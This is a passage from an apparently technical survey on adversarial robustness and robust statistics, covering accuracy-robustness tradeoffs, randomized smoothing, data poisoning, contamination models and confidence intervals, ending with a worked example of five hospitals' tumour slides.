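The last column compares each robust model with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. About half the matches are approximate. With only the exact matches, the average losses range from 4 to 14 points. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 gets 93.6% of clean images and 75.3% of attacked images right, while the best ordinary model gets 99.5% of clean images right. The CIFAR-10 models in the comparison date from 2018 to 2024.

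These scores apply only to the kind of change tested. *Auto-ART* (2026) measures perturbation size in several ways on ten RobustBench models and reports failures that a test with only one measure would miss.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

In the model with 40,000 weak features, the best classifier for clean data is right 98.7% of the time, but an attacker who moves every feature by 0.02 reduces this to 9%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right on 84% of inputs, attacked or not. More training data would not change these figures, because the attack makes the otherwise useful weak features harmful.

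The change of 0.02 is tiny for each feature, but over 40,000 features it adds up to a distance of 0.02 × √40,000 = 4, and the centres of the two classes are only about 4.5 apart.

For real images, the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy may be avoidable. If images of different classes are always more than 2ρ apart, a rule that gives each input the class of the nearest possible clean image is right on both clean and attacked inputs. People also recognize attacked images easily, which suggests that the images still contain the information needed to classify them. In Bunzel's comparison, two robust models each score 0.4 points higher than their ordinary counterparts on clean images. Such exceptions are rare, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that robustness always reduces clean accuracy by a fixed amount.

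Another explanation is that robust classification needs more data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studies two normally distributed classes centred at θ* and −θ*. The vector θ* has length √d, where d is the number of features, and the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of up to order d^(1/4). In this model, one training example can be enough to classify clean inputs well, but classifying attacked inputs takes about √d times as many examples.

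A simple classifier shows why. Suppose the data have d = 10,000 features, each with mean 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and noise with standard deviation 5. The classifier multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results to get a weight vector w, and classifies a new input x by the sign of w · x. With one training example, w · x for an input from the positive class is about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so errors are extremely rare.

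An attacker who moves every feature by 0.5 can lower w · x by half the sum of the absolute weights. With one training example, most of each weight is noise, and the weights average about 4.1 in absolute value instead of 1. The attack lowers w · x by about 20,000, enough to make nearly every answer wrong. With ten examples, the average absolute weight is 1.5, so the attack lowers w · x by 7,500 and the classifier is still right about 99.6% of the time.

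The noise in the weights shrinks like 1/√n, so n must grow with the square of the noise level, and that square is of order √d. For d = 100 million and a noise level of 50, one example would be enough to classify clean inputs, but classifying attacked inputs would take about 1,000. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) gives a similar calculation for this classifier. Schmidt and colleagues prove that other learning methods also need many more examples for attacked inputs.

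The extra examples don't all need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that one labelled example and enough unlabelled ones are sufficient for robust learning in the same model. The data vary most along the line through the two class centres, so the learner can find that line from unlabelled data, and a single label shows which end belongs to which class.

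The gap also depends on the distribution. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) reports that the gap disappears for nonlinear classifiers on mixtures in which each feature takes one of two values. If those values are 1 and −1, rounding every feature to the nearer one undoes any perturbation smaller than 1. The √d result therefore shows that robustness can require far more data, but not how much more a particular image classifier needs.

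### A guarantee from random noise

Unlike adversarial training, randomized smoothing offers a proof that a particular prediction is safe. It runs an existing classifier f on many copies of the input, each with normal noise of standard deviation σ added to every coordinate, and reports the class that f chooses most often.

Suppose f chooses class A with probability p on noisy copies of x. An attacker who moves x by a vector δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The most harmful case is a classifier whose region for class A is the half of the space on one side of a flat boundary, perpendicular to δ, that the cloud moves towards. The probability of A then drops to

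Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. No other classifier with the same p does worse. The probability stays above one half, and the answer stays the same, as long as

‖δ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. For σ = 0.5, it is 0.64 when p = 0.9 and 1.16 when p = 0.99. More noise increases this radius only if f can still classify the noisy input correctly.

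Smoothing in effect converts a local perturbation into a small change in total variation. An input and its perturbed copy are different points, so the total variation distance between them is 1. Adding noise to both turns them into overlapping distributions, and for a perturbation of 0.1σ the distance between these is 0.04, the same as for the drift in case B.

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight guarantee of this kind and used it to certify 49% accuracy on ImageNet against any perturbation of length below 0.5. A typical ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. A perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over these values changes each by only about a third of a step on a 255-step scale, while RobustBench allows changes of up to four steps.

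In practice the defender doesn't know p and has to estimate it from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Even if all of 100,000 copies get the same class, a certificate with a failure probability of 0.001 can't extend beyond about 3.8σ. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that ordinary normal noise certifies only round regions, and describes extensions that use different amounts of noise in different directions.

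### When "small" has no agreed meaning

The limit of 8/255 is useful for photographs because a person still sees the same object in an image altered that little. Text has no comparable limit. Adding one word, such as "not", can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and preserve it. Which prompts count as close depends on whether we count edited words or compare the model's internal numerical representations. Without an agreed distance, neither a W∞ ball around a prompt nor a certified radius has a clear meaning.

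Replacing a few words in a long prompt with arbitrary ones more closely resembles the outlier model, if each word is treated as a data point. But the whole request can depend on one word, so the remaining words may not be enough to reconstruct the request.

Models that take both images and text have the same difficulty with their text input. *The Pen is Mightier than the Pixel* (2026) describes earlier work that protected data by combining image noise with text triggers, which spoiled the training of models that match pictures with captions. It suggests that larger vision-language models such as LLaVA may resist these protections better because of their size and extensive training, and notes that few studies have examined these larger models.

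### Corrupting the training set or the input

In the weak-feature model, moving every feature by 0.02 reduces accuracy to 9%, whether the attacker alters the training data or the inputs. Corrupting the training data has a longer-lasting effect because the trained model then gets most clean inputs wrong for as long as it is in use, whereas altering an input affects only that prediction, so the attacker must alter the next input as well.

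Training on clean data does not protect a classifier from altered inputs, since the classifier that falls from 98.7% to 9% was trained on clean data. Randomized smoothing does not protect against corrupted training data either, because it certifies that a prediction will not change near a given input even if the prediction is wrong. A smoothed classifier trained on unlearnable images could be wrong on almost every input while each wrong prediction is certified as stable.

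The most damaging noise also differs between training and test images. Huang and colleagues chose noise that raised a trained network's loss, as an attacker would for a test image. They found that adding this noise to each training image did not stop a new network from learning. According to Liu and colleagues, later work made such noise effective in training too, but only by running the search for the noise for 250 steps instead of 20.

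Adversarial training helps in both settings because no point moves by more than ρ in either. It has no such guarantee against outliers, because it treats false labels as true and because a trigger can change a few pixels by far more than ρ. Tao and colleagues cite experiments in which adversarial training made backdoor attacks stronger, possibly because it discourages the model from using weak but genuine features and so leaves it more dependent on a conspicuous trigger.

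An attacker may also alter both the training set and the inputs. If training images can move by up to ρ₁ and test images by up to ρ₂, an altered test image can be as far as ρ₁ + ρ₂ from where the same image would be in the corrupted training data. If both limits are 8/255, adversarial training would need a radius of 16/255 for the same guarantee, and the best CIFAR-10 model already misclassifies a quarter of the images at 8/255.

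## Choosing a contamination model for real data

The data are often a poor guide to which model fits. In the running example, the fifty readings at 20 in case A are easy to see, but the drifted readings in case B look like a good sample. Asking how the errors arose usually helps more. People make mistakes one record at a time, by mistyping a number or mislabelling an image, and leave the other records correct, whereas an instrument or a laboratory procedure affects everything that passes through it.

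A more direct check is to remeasure a random sample of records with greater care. Suppose an analyst remeasures 200. If 190 agree with the old values to within measurement noise and ten are far off, the outlier model fits, with ε around 5%. If nearly all differ a little, the corruption is local, and the average difference estimates ρ. Some data sets will show both patterns.

### What a wrong choice costs

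Trimming does not correct a drift. In case B, deleting the lowest and highest 5% of the readings leaves the mean 0.1 too high. Trimming can increase the error when most readings are wrong. If nine of ten thermometers read half a degree too high, the tenth looks like the outlier, and deleting it raises the error of the average from 0.45 to 0.5 degrees.

Suppose the analyst expects a local perturbation of at most 0.1 and uses the sample mean, but the data come from case A. The expected bound on the error is 0.1 plus sampling noise, but the actual error is 1.0. A larger radius ρ can account for the outliers, but as the regression with faulty responses showed, it may have to be so large that the guarantee is useless.

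If both kinds of error are plausible, stability-based filters handle them together. Pittas and Pensia note that some versions need no value for ρ. These versions still need an upper limit on ε, and setting it too high also has drawbacks.

### Rare cases look like errors

Filters also remove correct points. Suppose hospital stays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 days. Deleting the longest 5% lowers the mean to 8.4 days, even if every record is correct. *Estimating Density Models with Truncation Boundaries using Score Matching* (2019) describes an experiment with 500 good points and 50 outliers in which the filter's outlier share was set to 20%, about twice the true figure. The filter removed good points too, and an ordinary fit got worse as the trimming became more aggressive. A method that accounted for the missing edges of the data lost very little accuracy.

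Removing suspected poison can reduce accuracy mainly for one group. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied image classifiers on two data sets with small subgroups, such as water birds photographed on land. One defence it tested deletes training examples with isolated gradients, since these may be poison. The defence also deleted many genuine examples from the small groups. In one comparison, accuracy on the worst-classified group was 55% when the minority examples were kept and 41% when the defence removed them.

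The opposite approach gives extra weight to difficult examples to help small groups. One such method trains a first model and picks out the examples that model gets wrong. In tests, it picked out 95–97% of the smallest group and only 5–10% of the largest groups, but also 98–100% of the poisoned examples. The extra weight then strengthened the attack, in one case raising its success rate from 0% to over 97%. Combining the two approaches did not solve the problem.

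Other studies found less damage. In two demographic data sets, the share of clean records that the filter in *Picket* (2020) kept differed by less than 0.05 between majority and minority groups for most attributes. In *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022), removing outliers from the misclassified examples improved accuracy for the worst-performing group on one language data set, probably because few of the removed examples belonged to that group. *CleanML* (2019) found that cleaning outliers mostly had an insignificant effect on classifiers, so the benefit of trimming is also uncertain. It is therefore worth counting what a filter removes from each group before accepting the result.

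Two methods can limit the loss. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) looks for abnormal records separately within each subgroup of each class, and checks each removal by retraining the model and testing it on clean data. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) spends a small budget on manual labels to decide what to remove. Deleting the most suspicious points from the reference data without labeling them first makes ordinary new points look abnormal, which causes false alarms.

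### When nobody knows ε

Many estimators do not need ε as an input. The median is the same calculation whether 1% or 10% of the readings are false. For normal data in many dimensions, *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* notes that a fast algorithm can reach the best rate without being given ε.

A confidence interval is harder, because it must contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 95%, and the possible error depends on ε. Luo and Gao work out the cost for normal readings under Huber contamination in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*. If the analyst knows ε, the shortest valid interval has a length of order

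1/√n + ε.

If the analyst knows only that ε is at most 5%, the order is

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)).

The first term remains even when the data contain no outliers at all, because the analyst can't be sure of that. Suppose the readings look exactly like a standard normal sample centred at 0. They could also be 95% genuine readings centred at some r above 0, plus 5% false readings that make up the difference. False readings can only add to the data, so this explanation requires

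0.95 · φ(x − r) ≤ φ(x)

for the values x that occur in the sample, where φ is the standard normal density. Taking logarithms gives rx − r²/2 ≤ 0.051. The largest of 1,000 normal readings is typically about 3.2, which allows r to be about 0.016. For a million readings the largest is about 4.9, and r can still be about 0.01. An honest interval has to include such values. With a thousand times as much data, this range shrinks by only about a third, while sampling noise shrinks by a factor of 32.

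The rates say little about actual widths, however. The table gives approximate widths of 95% intervals when the readings happen to be clean.

| Interval | 1,000 readings | 1,000,000 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Around the mean, assuming no outliers | 0.12 | 0.004 |
| Around the median, allowing for 5% outliers | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Luo and Gao's adaptive interval | 1.6 | 0.90 |

The adaptive interval keeps shrinking as clean data accumulate, whereas the median interval never gets narrower than about 0.13. But with its published constants, the adaptive interval would need an impractically large sample to become as narrow as the median interval. For now, the median with a believable upper limit on ε is the better choice. A smaller upper limit helps further. Luo and Gao show that not knowing ε widens the interval by at most a constant factor if the analyst can rule out values above 1/√n, or about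 3% for 1,000 readings. An audit can supply the limit. If a check of 300 random records finds no errors, ε is below 1% with 95% confidence.

The result also depends on the distribution's tails. For Laplace data, the same calculation allows r to be 0.051 at any sample size, so no valid interval can shrink to zero, even when the data are clean. For uniform readings, which have sharp edges, the interval's length is of order 1/n + ε. If the adversary can delete good readings as well as add false ones, the interval for normal data also no longer shrinks to zero. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (2025) finds the same difficulty with proportions, where an error bound does not give a valid interval unless ε is known.

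In d dimensions, the first term becomes 1/√(log(n/d)), and computation is also an obstacle. Statistical-query lower bounds suggest that achieving a region of diameter 1/√m requires a sample size and running time of about d raised to a power proportional to m, so halving the diameter quadruples the exponent.

Some regressions avoid this problem. Xie, Gao and Lafferty (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination*, assume that only the responses contain outliers and that these are unrelated to the inputs. To test a candidate slope, they map each residual into the range from −1 to 1, multiply it by the input, and average the products. If the inputs are symmetric around zero, this average is close to zero at the true slope, whatever the outliers are. The confidence interval contains every slope that passes the test. Its width is of order 1/((1 − ε)√n),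 and the method doesn't need to know ε. The sample size must be large compared with the square of the number of input variables. If the inputs can be corrupted too, even the best estimate has an error of order ε.

### A shift that the sample cannot reveal

As case B showed, no calculation on the sample can detect a drift, and neither can remeasuring the same records on the same instrument. An interval for case B must therefore add ρ = 0.1 on each side, and the value of ρ must come from a source other than these measurements.

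One source is calibration, in which the instrument measures an object whose true value is known. If a single reading has a standard deviation of 1, it takes about 400 reference readings to determine the offset to within 0.1. Measuring a second object with a different known value shows whether the error grows with the size of the reading.

Measuring some of the same objects with a second instrument gives an estimate of the difference between the two instruments' offsets. Suppose the objects vary with standard deviation 1 and each instrument's noise has standard deviation 0.2. The difference between two readings of one object then has standard deviation 0.28, so 50 objects give the average difference with a standard error of 0.04. Measuring 50 different objects on each instrument would raise the standard error to 0.2, because the variation between objects would no longer cancel. Neither comparison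 can detect an offset that the instruments share, such as both reading 0.1 too high.

A small trusted set, such as a hundred records that an expert has checked against the original source, can reveal both outliers and shifts. But it can miss rare cases, since a random set of 100 records has a 37% chance of containing nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the data.

After subtracting a measured offset, the analyst can use a smaller ρ, but it must still cover the uncertainty in the offset and the variation from one object to the next.

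### Which changes count as small

Whether a change fits within a Wasserstein budget depends on the distance chosen.

In a greyscale image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, nobody would notice if every pixel were brightened by 0.01, but turning a black square of 10 by 10 pixels white might hide the one detail that matters. Both changes have a Euclidean length of 10. Measured by the largest change to any pixel, the first has a size of 0.01 and the second has a size of 1. Neither distance handles a small sideways movement of the camera well, because such a movement can change almost every pixel near an edge without changing what the picture shows.

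An embedding, the list of numbers that a trained network computes from an input, can stay nearly the same under such movements. Distances between embeddings depend on what the network learned. Images from two scanners will be far apart if the network relies on stain colour, and close together if it does not. For text, edit distance counts changed characters or words, so changing a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg produces only a tiny distance.

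In tables of numbers, the choice of units causes the same problem. A common remedy, which Xu and colleagues also use, is to normalize the data before measuring distances. But dividing each column by its standard deviation lets outliers affect the scale. In case A they raise the standard deviation from 1 to about 4.5, so a drift of 0.1 would count as only 0.022.

The distance used to measure the final error also matters. For a list of proportions, *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* shows that outliers add an error of order ε in total variation but √ε in Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the proportions. If a category's proportion rises from 0 to 1%, for example, the proportion changes by 0.01 but its square root changes by 0.1.

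It seems best to start with changes that should not affect the answer, such as a different scanner or a paraphrase by someone who knows the subject, and measure them under each candidate distance. A useful distance is small for these changes and large for changes that should affect the answer.

### One data set from five hospitals

Suppose five hospitals each contribute 2,000 tissue slides to a data set for training a tumour classifier. Hospital E has a different scanner, which makes its images 0.5 units darker. Within each hospital, the darkness of slides has a standard deviation of about 1 unit. Tumour tissue itself is 2 units darker than healthy tissue. Tumour slides make up 30% of the slides at E, which treats more serious cases, and 10% elsewhere. About 1% of the labels are wrong.

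An analyst who treated the scanner difference as outliers would have to set ε to at least 20%, and a filter that worked would delete hospital E's patients from the data. A more cautious filter would probably miss the difference, because the difference raises the overall variance in darkness by only about a tenth. If the analyst treated everything as local perturbation, about 100 wrong labels would stay in the training set as if they were correct.

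The scanner is the easier problem, so the analyst starts there. Hospital E rescans 50 of its slides on another hospital's machine. If each scan has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average difference has a standard error of 0.02, and the estimated offset is 0.5 ± 0.04. Subtracting this offset from E's images leaves a small error shared by all of them, and the spread of the 50 differences shows how much the scanner's effect varies between slides. E's slides are 0.9 units darker on average, but 0.4 of that comes from its extra tumours, so shifting E's images until their average matches the other hospitals' would be cheaper than rescanning but would overcorrect for the scanner.

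To check the labels, a second pathologist rereads 60 random slides from each hospital and finds three errors among the 300. This puts ε at about 1%, with a 95% upper limit of 2.6%. The analyst then searches each hospital's slides separately for labels that do not seem to match the image, so that any remaining scanner difference does not affect the search. The pathologist rereads the few hundred most suspicious slides. Wrong labels are corrected, and rare tumours with correct labels stay in the dataset.

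The remaining scanner error affects colours but not shapes, so it makes more sense to vary the colours of the training images within the measured range than to let every pixel change independently. Testing on each of the five hospitals in turn, after training on the other four, gives some idea of how the classifier would perform at a new hospital.

Label errors also limit how precisely the analyst can estimate how common tumours are. In the data, 14% of the slides carry a tumour label. Sampling noise alone gives an interval of ±0.7 percentage points, but up to 2.6% of the original labels may be wrong, which widens the interval to ±3.3 points. The sampling interval and the bound on label errors can each fail 5% of the time, so the combined interval has a confidence of at least 90%.

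All this depends on hospital E still having its slides. If it has thrown them away and nobody has calibration records for the scanner, the analyst can't separate the scanner's effect from the patients' effect, and can only repeat the analysis for a range of plausible offsets and report how much the answers change.
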